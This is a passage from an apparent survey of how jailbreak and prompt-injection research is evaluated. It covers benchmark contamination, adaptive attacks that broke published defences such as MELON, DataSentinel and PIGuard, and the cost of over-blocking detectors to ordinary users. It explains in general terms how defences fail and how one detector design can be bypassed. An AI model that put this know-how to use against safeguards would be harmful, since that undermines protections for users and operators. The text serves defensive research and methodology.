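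A developer can have a legitimate reason to train a model on public benchmark prompts, since they are examples of requests it should refuse. Chao and colleagues offered their records of successful attacks as training data for this purpose, and the defence in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) was trained partly on prompts from JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench. Such training may well make a model safer, but the model's ASR on those benchmarks no longer estimates how it will respond to new requests. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that comparing two versions of a system on a benchmark is also unfair if only the newer version was trained on it.

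If a share c of the test prompts was in the training data, then

measured ASR = c × (ASR on seen prompts) + (1 − c) × (ASR on new prompts).

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports c for one collection of safety training data. The overlap was 2 of 520 prompts for AdvBench, 3 of 200 for the harmful part of XSTest, and 196 of 1,000 for BeaverTails, including 185 exact matches. If a model refused all 196 and complied with 30% of the rest, its ASR on BeaverTails would be 24% instead of 30%. The researchers removed the overlapping prompts to avoid this error. On AdvBench, the two overlapping prompts could change the ASR by at most 0.4 percentage points.

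Reviewers can reasonably ask researchers to check for overlap between training and test prompts. This takes little effort, but it mostly catches copies. *HARC* (2026) reports that one of its training sets covered the same topics as its test prompts without sharing any exact prompt. A model can't have memorised the test prompts from that set, but it may still have learned to refuse a certain style of request. Researchers who start from a company's released model usually can't check what the company trained it on.

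The error tends to favour defence papers, because a defence looks stronger when the model has already learned to refuse the test prompts. It usually hurts attack papers, unless the authors developed the attack on the same prompts.

### Experiments with new prompts

Young (2025) comes closest to a direct comparison in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Young tested ten guard models, which screen requests before they reach the main model, on 1,300 public prompts and 145 written for the study. All ten were less accurate on the new prompts. Accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8% for Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model overall, and by 6.5 points for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the most consistent. With 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, so chance can't explain Qwen3Guard-8B's drop.

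But contamination is only one possible explanation. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as research or ordinary business, which makes the harm harder to recognise regardless of whether a model has seen the public sets. The public group also seems to include several hundred harmless conversations, so accuracy on it doesn't only measure how well the models catch harmful requests. In addition, Young reports 1,445 prompts, but the listed sources add up to 1,545.

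Golchin and Wetter reworded prompts to make their malicious purpose less obvious, and the average attack success rate across ten models rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench, from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench, and from 3.5% to 88.1% on StrongREJECT. This is strong evidence that refusals depend on wording, but weaker evidence of contamination, because the rewording is itself an effective jailbreak and could work on a model that had never seen the three sets. GPT-5.1 both rewrote the prompts and judged the responses, so its criteria for a successful answer may have influenced the rates.

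In 2024, Chao and colleagues found roughly similar success rates on old and new prompts, whereas contamination should have lowered the rates on the old ones. However, their target models dated from 2023 and January 2024, when the older sets had been public for only a few months. Only 18 prompts came from AdvBench, so the standard error for that group could be as large as 12 points, enough to hide a considerable difference.

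There is therefore little direct evidence on how much contamination lowers measured success rates. None of these studies compares old and new prompts known to be equally difficult. A better experiment would test both sets on two models, one trained before the old set came out and one trained after. Suppose the earlier model's ASR is 20% on the old prompts and 25% on the new ones, and the later model's is 5% and 20%. The earlier model's 5-point gap suggests that the new prompts are harder to refuse. Subtracting it from the later model's 15-point gap leaves 10 points as the estimated effect of contamination.

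Plain requests would be a poor choice for this experiment because six of Golchin and Wetter's ten models complied with fewer than 2% of the original AdvBench prompts, and a rate that low can hardly fall further. For the same reason, AdvBench without an attack no longer distinguishes most of these models. The experimenters would need an attack of moderate strength, or many responses per prompt, to detect a difference.

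### Public, private and renewed sets

Public sets let outsiders inspect the prompts. Souly and colleagues, Chouldechova and colleagues, and Golchin and Wetter could find harmless, unanswerable and duplicate prompts only because the developers had released them. Chao and colleagues made openness a principle of JailbreakBench after earlier researchers had withheld their prompts, which made their results impossible to reproduce. They considered the risk of releasing the material small because most attack code was already public and most of the requested information was available through search engines.

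Maple and colleagues are more worried that once a benchmark is open, developers can train on its prompts and tune their systems against its judge, which improves scores without making models more robust. AILuminate, the general safety benchmark from MLCommons, has more than 24,000 prompts per language, split between a public practice set and a private official set. For the jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons publishes the attack categories, the scoring rules and the judge's error rates. It withholds the specific attacks, the jailbroken prompts, the code and the judge's instructions, but authorised auditors and researchers can examine them under controlled conditions. By the time the jailbreak benchmark was released, one member organisation had reviewed the attack implementations.

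A conference reviewer without such access has to accept many of a paper's claims without checking them. Three of the five larger models in the MLCommons test gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be robust, may have misunderstood the transformed prompts, or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, and that errors by the judge may also have contributed. A reviewer would need the prompts and responses, not just the published averages, to start separating these explanations.

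Developers can also replace a public set regularly. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) describes a procedure that uses existing attacks and a few development models to generate candidate prompts, then selects an effective subset. Repeating the procedure produces a new edition with little human work. The prompts were more effective than existing benchmarks on 13 models not used in the selection. Because the procedure chooses prompts for their effectiveness, this result is not evidence that the older benchmarks were contaminated.

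Results from two editions of a benchmark are comparable only if someone runs the same models on both, which may be impossible after a company retires a model. Golchin and Wetter had this problem within a single study, when they had to replace Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4 for their StrongREJECT experiments.

For a single paper the trade-off is less severe, because publishing a prompt cannot contaminate a model that has finished training. Authors could report results on a full public benchmark, to allow comparison with other work, and on new prompts written after they had fixed the model and the defence. They could give reviewers both sets in the supplementary material and release the new prompts after the decision, unless the prompts were dangerous. Later models might be trained on them, but anyone could still check the original result. Ideally, someone other than the authors would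 write the new prompts, since people who want their defence to succeed may unintentionally write easy ones.

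## Whether published defences survive attackers who adapt

Testing with new prompts shows whether a defence works against unfamiliar requests. Real attackers also change their methods once they know which defence they face, and many papers include no test for this.

### Why a defence is harder to review than an attack

One success can prove that an attack works, but a defence has to hold against every attack that its threat model allows, including those nobody has thought of yet. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, pointed out this asymmetry in research on image classifiers. For a defence D, the number that matters is

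worst-case ASR(D) = the maximum of ASR(a, D) over all attacks a that the threat model allows.

Researchers can try only some of the possible attacks on a defence, so the highest success rate they find is a lower bound on the worst case. That is enough to show that an attack works, but claiming that a defence works means claiming an upper bound, which no list of failed attacks can establish. Even when 100 old attacks all fail, the confidence interval for the success rate covers only attacks drawn from the same source, not one that somebody designs after reading the paper.

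Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, conclude that an experiment can at best fail to prove that a defence is broken. A reviewer therefore has to judge how hard a paper's authors tried to break the defence. A static test runs a fixed list of old attacks, while an adaptive attacker studies the particular defence and looks for a way around it. According to Nasr and colleagues, papers on language models mostly rely on static tests, or on generic automated attacks with small budgets.

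Testing defences with adaptive attacks instead of static ones makes a large difference to the results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful static and adaptive attacks on each of several defences. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average attack success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The researchers were proposing a rival defence, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in the others.

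In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li found a similar contrast in 21 scenarios where one language model attacks another. The attack success rate was 0–1% for the attacker's first message alone, and 8.3–19.0% when the attacker could see the responses and try again for 15 rounds. Some of this increase may come from repetition alone, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time. To measure adaptation, a study should compare 15 adaptive attempts with 15 that ignore the responses.

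### What a convincing test reports

Researchers who test a defence should report what the attacker knew, since this can change the result considerably. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs a model a second time without the user's real request and checks whether it takes the same actions. Nasr and colleagues broke it in 76% of cases on one model with an automated attacker that knew nothing about the defence, and in 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the design, which is sensible for any published defence. Those testing a defence should also state whether the attacker could see the model's weights, the probabilities it assigned to possible outputs, or only its text.

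The amount of harmful training matters just as much. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tests defences meant to stop people from removing a released model's safety training by training it further on harmful examples. Papers on these defences usually fix the amount of harmful training in advance, but an attacker who has the weights can simply continue. The researchers applied six defences to four open models and ran the same attack on each combination for three full passes through the data at three learning rates. Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.37 on the StrongREJECT scale from 0 to 1. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model, and in several runs the model became less capable as it became more harmful.

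Zloczower and colleagues cite a 2019 recommendation by Carlini and others to plot attack success rate against the number of attack steps and confirm that doubling the steps doesn't raise it. A reviewer can read such a plot in seconds. If the curve is still rising where it ends, the reported success rate depends on the number of steps as well as on the defence.

Effort is harder to report because it means how much work went into breaking this particular defence. Authors often take an "adaptive" attack that broke an earlier defence and run it unchanged on their own. They could instead list what they tried, why they expected it to work and what happened. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for defences that check an agent's actions from outside the model. It specifies an attacker who knows the rules the defence enforces,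 several kinds of attack, and measurements of usefulness and overhead alongside attack success. It also states what a near-zero or a high attack success rate would mean, which makes a bad result harder to explain away afterwards.

### The re-tests of 2018 and 2020

This problem is older than chatbots. In the 2010s, many groups proposed defences against tiny changes to images that fool classifiers. Attackers usually find these changes by following the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error.

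Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences that ICLR had accepted in 2018, which were all the accepted defences that claimed to resist an attacker with full access to the model, except two with mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine worked by making the gradient useless to attackers, which stopped the standard attacks but left the classifier vulnerable. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) counts all seven as circumvented, which slightly overstates the original result. One of the other two trained the classifier on attacks that were optimised during training. That classifier still labelled 47% of images correctly under attack, and the re-test didn't contradict the claims made for the defence.

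Seven of the nine defences failed, or 78%. This can be treated as a failure rate because the nine were nearly all the defences of their kind at one conference. Nine is a small sample for estimating the rate among similar papers, however, and the 95% interval runs from 45% to 94%.

Authors responded by testing more thoroughly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team re-tested thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, almost all of which had already undergone adaptive tests, and circumvented every one. Most added no robustness. The attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than those in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the defences' authors, and all who replied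 accepted that the attacks worked.

An adaptive test in a paper is not enough to show that a defence is robust, because the test may be weak. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, but they had picked each one to illustrate a different idea, so the result is not a failure rate for the three conferences. They did choose the papers before attacking them and reported on all of them, so they were not publishing only their successes.

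*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no defence for image classifiers yet combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and the ability to scale to large models.

### Twelve language-model defences in 2025

Nasr and colleagues repeated the exercise with twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers attacked each defence with whichever of their methods they thought most likely to work, and checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out mistakes by the judge.

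To test defences against prompt injection, they mostly used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as handling messages and travel bookings. The table gives their results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target model where they tested it. "Paper" means they cite no conference or journal for the defence, although one may have accepted it.

| Defence | Where it appeared | ASR, static test | ASR, adaptive attack |
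|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Paper, 2024 | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Web page, 2024 | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Paper, 2024 | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | NeurIPS 2024 | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Paper, 2024 | – | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Paper, 2025 | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI detector | Software release, 2024 | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Paper, 2025 | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | ACL 2025 | 0% | 71% |
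| Model Armor | Google product, 2025 | 28% | 90% |
| DataSentinel | IEEE S&P 2025 | up to 7% | over 80% |
| MELON | ICML 2025 | 0% | 89% |

The static rates are from the re-test, except for DataSentinel. They are often higher than the original papers reported, partly because the target model is different. Meta SecAlign, for example, is a defended model, and its reported static rate was 2%. RPO, Circuit Breakers and StruQ have a dash because the static comparison covered only AgentDojo. The DataSentinel figures instead measure the share of old attacks that the detector missed and how accurately the target model then performed the attacker's task.

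At least four of the twelve defences had passed peer review, at NeurIPS, ICML, ACL (a language processing conference) and IEEE S&P (a computer security conference). Adaptive attacks succeeded at least 70% of the time against each of the four. In a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, at least one human participant succeeded in every scenario they compared, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

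These results do not show what share of accepted defences would fail. The researchers chose the twelve to cover a range of techniques, and several are products or web pages that no conference reviewed. Even if they had drawn twelve accepted defences at random and broken all of them, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would extend down to about 76%.

The selection also favoured defences that an attacker could break. Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the model plans all its actions before it reads any untrusted material, because attacks in most of the study's scenarios would fail against them by design. Such systems can do only certain tasks, but they may be much more robust on those tasks.

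Simple checks outside the model can also withstand adaptive attacks. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from a model under nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while an output filter written in ordinary program code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. A known secret is much easier to search for than harmful advice, so this result may not carry over to jailbreaks.

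In a separate re-test cited by *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues attacked eight published defences against prompt injection and broke each of them more than half the time.

### DataSentinel and the security conferences

Computer security researchers have long assumed that attackers adapt, so security conferences might screen defences better than machine learning conferences do. *DataSentinel*, which Liu, Jia and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) in May 2025, is a good test case because they did much of what the critics ask for.

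DataSentinel checks text before the main model reads it. It gives a second model a secret word and tells that model to repeat the word and ignore the text. If the second model fails to repeat the word, DataSentinel flags the text as containing instructions that distracted it. Liu and colleagues trained the second model to be especially easy to distract, using attacks they optimised against it during training.

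Liu and colleagues specified the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, and assumed the attacker knew everything except the secret word. They tested their detector against three adaptive attacks. It missed at most 6% of the contaminated texts, except when the attacker's task was of the same kind as the user's. In one such case it missed 87%, which they reported and explained. A reviewer using a checklist for adaptive evaluation would probably have been satisfied.

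Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) then re-tested the detector in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, using a new attack that needed neither the model's weights nor optimisation. The detector caught fewer than 13% of the contaminated texts for six of the seven tasks an attacker might want done, with a low of about 1.5%, and 53.5% for the seventh. The attacks got past the detector and achieved their aim up to 88% of the time. The researchers trace this to the design, which requires the detector to follow an attacker's instructions to notice them. A reviewer could have raised that objection from the description alone.

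They also conclude that the special training made the detector worse, because the untrained version missed far fewer of the new attacks. This conclusion is less convincing, because the untrained version caught the attacks mainly by flagging nearly everything, including 79% to 100% of harmless texts.

The same conference has accepted defences with much plainer faults. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) discusses an image defence whose paper claimed more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change each pixel by half of its full range. Such an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could do better than the 10% accuracy of guessing among ten digits. The defence paper also reported higher accuracy under attack than without one. Its evaluation code contained a bug, and *Cutting through buggy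 adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) reduced the defence's accuracy under attack to 0% by correcting one line. A paper from the previous year's conference made a similarly impossible claim. Carlini thinks the reviewers were either unable to do the work correctly or too overworked to do it.

These three papers were noticed because their defences failed, so they can't show whether IEEE S&P accepts fewer weak defences than NeurIPS or ICML. They do show that a leading security conference can accept a weak defence. The security field's habits of stating threat models and releasing code may still help after publication. Liu and colleagues did both, so Choudhary and colleagues could test the actual detector under nearly the same assumptions. USENIX Security, another security conference, has accepted Nasr and colleagues' re-test of twelve defences.

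### Results that change between submission and publication

Defence test results also depend on timing, because developers replace target models and old attacks often stop working on the new ones. In experiments by Nasr and colleagues, AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a defence that did nothing would have got a perfect score. An adaptive search succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of scenarios. Papers should therefore always report each attack's success rate against the undefended model. If that rate is close to zero, the attack is too weak to test a defence.

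Attacks also improve. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote and tested new attack algorithms, starting from a library of more than 30 existing ones. They mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas. On Meta SecAlign, the best earlier algorithm succeeded on 41 of 50 test items after careful tuning, and the best new one succeeded on all 50. On an OpenAI safety classifier, the best success rate on 40 harmful requests rose from 48% to 80%. The 80% is probably a little too high, because it is the best result from about 100 variants tested on those same 40 requests, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

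In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. *Claudini* proposes automated search as the minimum standard for testing a defence. The two positions are compatible if researchers run the automated search first and then try to break the defence themselves.

A better attacking model can also lower a defence's score without any new algorithm. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested the same defending models against different attacking models, and the defenders' scores fell as the attackers got stronger. Against the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, the defending model Gemini 3.6 Flash had a resistance score of 1%. The researchers also found it hard to compare their attack with earlier adaptive ones, because few have code that others can run. Anyone who wants to test a defence against one of those earlier attacks may have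 to rebuild it from its description, and a poor copy will make the defence look stronger than it is.

Conference schedules add to the problem, because a stronger attack can appear while a paper is still under review. The re-test by Nasr and colleagues came out about three months after the Meta SecAlign paper, roughly as long as ICML's review takes. The NeurIPS rule on contemporaneous work is fair for comparing two defences, but a new attack that breaks a defence makes the claim of robustness false, even if the authors couldn't have known about it. Authors could limit the damage by claiming only that the defence had withstood specific attacks, with a given budget and model version, by a given date, because that claim would remain true.

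### What a defence costs ordinary users

A defence, like an overcautious model, can lower the attack success rate by rejecting so many inputs that it also blocks harmless ones, and readers can't see this if a paper reports only attack success. Liu and colleagues tested an early version of PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, and found that it caught every attack of one kind but also flagged 60% to 100% of harmless texts, depending on the task.

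When attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most alarms false. Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 documents a day, 10 of them contain injected instructions, and a detector catches all 10 but also flags 5% of the rest. The detector will raise about 510 alarms a day, of which about 2% are real.

Nasr and colleagues measured what share of ordinary tasks Gemini 2.5 Pro completed when it was not under attack. It completed 74% without a defence and about the same with Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching. It completed 58% with MELON and only 39% with either PIGuard or the Protect AI detector. PIGuard was the most robust of these defences, but it stopped the model from completing almost half of the tasks it otherwise completed.

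Some damage doesn't appear in such figures. If a model is translating customer reviews and one contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model can obey the sentence, translate it, or leave it out. Leaving it out counts as a success for security, and the translation still reads well, but the user has lost part of the text. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), from the University of Illinois, reports a benchmark of 1,168 examples that distinguishes these outcomes. It measures security as the share of cases in which the model did not obey, and fidelity as the share in which it kept the content the task needed.

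| Model and defence | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, none | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 50.9% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% |

The two defences for the 8B model look equally secure, but DefensiveTokens loses more than half of the content that the task needed, and SecAlign loses about a quarter. None of the 48 configurations in the study scored high on both measures. But after further training on the benchmark's other tasks, a SecAlign model's fidelity in text editing rose from 46.5% to 83.2%, while its security stayed above 99%.

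These security figures, including SecAlign's 99.3% on the 70B model, come from fixed test items. An adaptive search broke a defended model of the same family in 96% of scenarios. Users can lose content to a defence that gives them little protection from a determined attacker.

### Partial protection and expensive tests

Supporters of these methods can reply that an imperfect defence can still be useful, as locks and spam filters are. Rando and colleagues mention the view that several imperfect layers may together be secure enough in practice. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors can stop careless or unsophisticated attackers, but they did not set out in their experiments to measure how much harder a defence makes an attack.

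When the automated search succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of 13 queries. The median rose to 14 with Spotlighting, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. These medians exclude scenarios in which the search never succeeded, which made up 29% of the total for PIGuard. With GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%, although results varied a lot between runs and the researchers expect that a larger budget would raise the 47% figure.

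Whether an increase from 13 to 46 queries matters depends on the setting. If a provider blocks an account after 20 suspicious requests, the increase could stop many attacks. It makes almost no difference if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the system. Researchers could reasonably claim that a defence makes attacks take more effort, but they would have to report that effort with and without the defence and name a setting in which the difference matters. Most of the twelve defences had instead been presented with attack success rates near zero.

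Layering defences helps only if the layers miss different attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes a defence that checks both the user's input and the model's response, and attributes most of the improvement over an input check alone to the response check. Two layers that each stop 90% of attacks let 1% through if they fail independently, but 10% if they miss the same attacks, and an adaptive attacker will look for attacks that both miss.

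Another objection is that strong tests cost too much for most academic groups. The search by Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries in each of 80 scenarios, or as many as 64,000 runs for one defence on one model. AgentDojo has 629 security cases, and *Agent Swarms* also used only 80 scenarios to save money. Requiring this much spending would favour large companies, some of which sell the systems being tested.

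However, a test that takes much less effort is often enough to show that a defence doesn't work. With a limit of 50 queries per scenario, or 4,000 runs, the same search would have found at least half of its successes against each of the seven add-on defences tested on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Choudhary and colleagues needed no optimisation, and Carlini needed one line of code. More demanding tests are necessary mainly for defences that survive the easier ones. Nasr and colleagues advise academic authors to spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, since they know it best, and to release it in a form that other people can easily attack.

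## What checklists, shared code and reproductions catch

Authors who release a defence for others to attack do more than machine learning conferences require. NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist about their experiments and encourages them to share code, but it leaves repeating the experiments to volunteers. Checklists, shared code and reproductions can each expose some of the faults behind a misleading attack success rate (ASR).

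### The NeurIPS checklist

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes how the checklist began. Researchers proposed it at NeurIPS in late 2018 because machine learning papers kept having the same gaps in experimental method. NeurIPS tried it on the final versions of that year's accepted papers and required it with every submission in 2019. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues announced a new version as program chairs in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021).

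The current template from NeurIPS (2026) has 16 questions:

- Two ask whether the abstract and introduction match the results, and whether the paper discusses its limitations.
- One is about mathematical assumptions and proofs.
- Five are about experiments: whether others could reproduce them, whether code and data are open, which settings the authors used and how they chose them, whether there are error bars, and how much computing the work took.
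- Three are about the code of ethics, effects on society, and safeguards for releasing risky data or models.
- Two are about the licences and documentation of data, code and models.
- Two are about the treatment of human participants.
- The last asks authors to describe any language model that is an important part of their method.

Authors answer each question on the NeurIPS checklist with yes, no or N/A and add a justification of one or two sentences. Reviewers, area chairs and ethics reviewers see the answers, and NeurIPS publishes the final checklist with the paper. If a submission has no checklist, NeurIPS rejects it without review.

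Answering "no" on the NeurIPS checklist seldom has consequences. NeurIPS accepts it with a proper justification, such as that error bars would take too much computation. Authors may also decline to share code unless it is central to the paper, as with a new benchmark. NeurIPS warns that a "no" will be poorly received on only a few questions, such as whether the claims match the results and whether others could reproduce the experiments. The leniency makes sense because authors who expected a penalty for admitting a weakness would have a reason to hide it.

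NeurIPS invites reviewers to use the checklist but doesn't require them to verify the answers, so a "yes" gets little scrutiny. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that the checklist "verifies intention, not execution", since someone who fabricated their results could fill it in just as easily.

### Marking the imaginary paper

Suppose every checklist answer is truthful for the imaginary paper that reports 65% for the new attack and 40% for the older one. The table lists faults from earlier sections, each with the closest checklist question.

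| Fault | Closest question | Would a truthful answer expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence intervals | Error bars | Yes |
| No version given for the target model | Licences, where authors should also state versions | Yes |
| Only one target model | Limitations | Probably |
| One response per goal for the older attack, many for the new one | Experimental settings | Only if the authors list the number for both |
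| A poorly tuned older attack | Experimental settings | Partly, since authors should explain how they chose settings |
| Best of 50 wordings, chosen on the test prompts | Computing resources | It gives a hint, since authors should disclose computing spent on unreported experiments |
| A judge that counted 20 failures as successes | Use of language models | No, authors only have to describe the judge |
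| Harmless or duplicate prompts | Licences and documentation | No |

The checklist is best at exposing missing information. It has no question about whether the judge is accurate or the prompts are harmful, although problems with either can do the most damage. A paper could report a correct confidence interval around a 65% attack success rate and answer "yes" on error bars, even if the attack worked on only 45% of the prompts.

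### What the checklist has changed

The share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to about 74% in 2019. But NeurIPS introduced the compulsory checklist and a policy of expecting code in the same year, so the checklist may explain little of the increase. Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the new measures improved the papers. About a third of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. Reviewers reported in 5,298 cases that a submission came with code. They looked at the code in 2,255 of these and found it useful in 1,315.

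*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024. The study recorded whether each experimental paper documented seven items, including its code, data and hardware, and compared the yearly rate of improvement before and after each conference introduced a checklist or similar guideline. Documentation improved faster afterwards in only 15 of the 35 combinations of conference and item, which is no better than chance. The exception was hardware, which authors described more often at all five conferences, especially NeurIPS.

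Checklists could still help in ways this comparison misses. Comparing rates of improvement can miss a single jump in the year a checklist is introduced, and documentation of an item can't keep improving quickly once most papers include it. At NeurIPS, five of the seven items did improve faster, but with so few items that could easily be luck.

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, found that the share of accepted papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five machine learning and computer vision conferences they examined. They put the share at 40% to 50%, depending on the conference, while Coakley and colleagues found 69% for 2024. The two studies cover different conferences, and Coakley and colleagues count any paper that mentions a link to its code. Some of those links lead to a page that has displayed "code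 coming soon" for more than a year.

Advice on how to share code may have little effect. NeurIPS recommends including files that list the other software a program needs, but *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025) found these files no more often in code from NeurIPS papers than in code from ICML or ICLR papers.

All these studies count what authors document or share. None measures whether papers with a checklist contain fewer errors.

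### The checklist assistant of 2024

In 2024 NeurIPS tested whether a language model could help authors with the checklist. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes the test. GPT-4 read each paper and its authors' checklist answers, then commented on each of that year's 15 questions. Its comments went only to the authors, unlike those of AI models that write reviews. Authors chose to use the assistant for 234 submissions.

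The assistant marked at least 8 of the 15 questions as needing improvement in every submission, and 12 or more in over half of them. About 70% of the 63 authors who answered surveys both before and after using it found it useful. Of the 52 written comments about problems, 20 described inaccuracies, which often arose because the assistant had overlooked something in the paper.

Goldberg and colleagues then tested how easily authors could fool the assistant. They gave another language model three attempts to rewrite the justifications without changing the papers, and average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications described hardware that the paper never mentioned or gave a made-up address for the code, and the assistant accepted them.

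The assistant read only the text of a paper, without following links or running anything. A current model would probably overlook less than GPT-4 did, but with the same limits even a perfect reader could confirm only that the imaginary paper reports 65%.

### What shared code adds

Code can reveal mistakes that are not visible in the text of a paper. Hicsonmez and colleagues list several, such as training on test data, leaving out difficult examples, or using undisclosed tricks to raise a score. Carlini was able to make a one-line correction to an image defence because the evaluation code was available.

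Reviewers rarely have time to study a whole program, so Hicsonmez and colleagues propose a smaller check. Authors would submit their models' outputs and their scoring script, and one reviewer would run the script and compare the results with the paper. In a trial, five experienced reviewers took about 5 minutes for a short script and 45 to 60 minutes for a long one. For a jailbreak paper, the outputs would be the target model's responses and the script would include the judge. Running it would catch arithmetic errors and show whether the authors had counted one response per goal or many.

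Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that authors could forge the outputs and that a matching score does not show that the experiment was sound. In the imaginary paper, the script would return 65% because the judge would repeat its 20 mistakes. But the reviewer would now have the responses and could read some of them.

### Thirty attacks rebuilt by AI agents

The largest reproduction of jailbreak research so far used AI agents to write the code. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, first posted in February and revised in July, rebuilt 30 published attacks. For 22 of them the agents could consult the original authors' code, and for the other 8 they had only the paper. The system works as follows:

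1. A planning agent reads the paper, and the code if there is any, and writes a detailed specification of the attack.
2. A coding agent turns the specification into a program and tests that it runs.
3. An auditing agent compares the program with the specification line by line and sends it back if anything is missing or different. This can happen several times.
4. The system runs the attack under the paper's own conditions, as far as possible with the same prompts, target model and judge, and compares the success rate with the published one.
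5. If the new rate is more than 10 points too low, another agent looks for the cause and gets one chance to repair the program.

Building an attack took 28 minutes on average. The reproduced success rates averaged 0.26 points higher than the published ones, with differences ranging from −16 to +20 points. The average is small mostly because high and low results cancelled out. The mean absolute difference was 5.7 points. Recalculating it from the published and reproduced rates gives 5.9, because three of the listed differences don't match those rates.

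By the same rates, 18 of the 30 results were within 5 points of the original and 6 were more than 10 points away. Chance alone could produce differences of this average size. If two teams ran the same attack on separate random sets of 50 prompts, and its true success rate was 85%, their results would differ by 5.7 points on average. The reproductions are good evidence that most of these papers didn't greatly misreport their results, but they can't confirm small differences between attacks.

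The 30 attacks come from 26 papers, four of which supplied two variants each. Fang and colleagues considered only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench and took one setting from each, usually the newest GPT model in the main results. They left out attacks that use images and attacks that need access to a model's internals, such as GCG. Because the 30 attacks are not a random sample, they don't show what share of all published attacks would reproduce. A count of eligible papers and abandoned attempts would help readers judge how selective the list is.

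Six attacks fell far enough short of their published rates to get the extra repair step, which cut their average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without it, the average across all attacks would have been about 1.5 to 2 points below the published rates. Four other attacks ended up more than 10 points above their published rates, and no agent tried to bring those down. Fang and colleagues attribute the largest excess, 20 points, partly to more effective retries. Such retries also make the reproduction a different attack in some respects.

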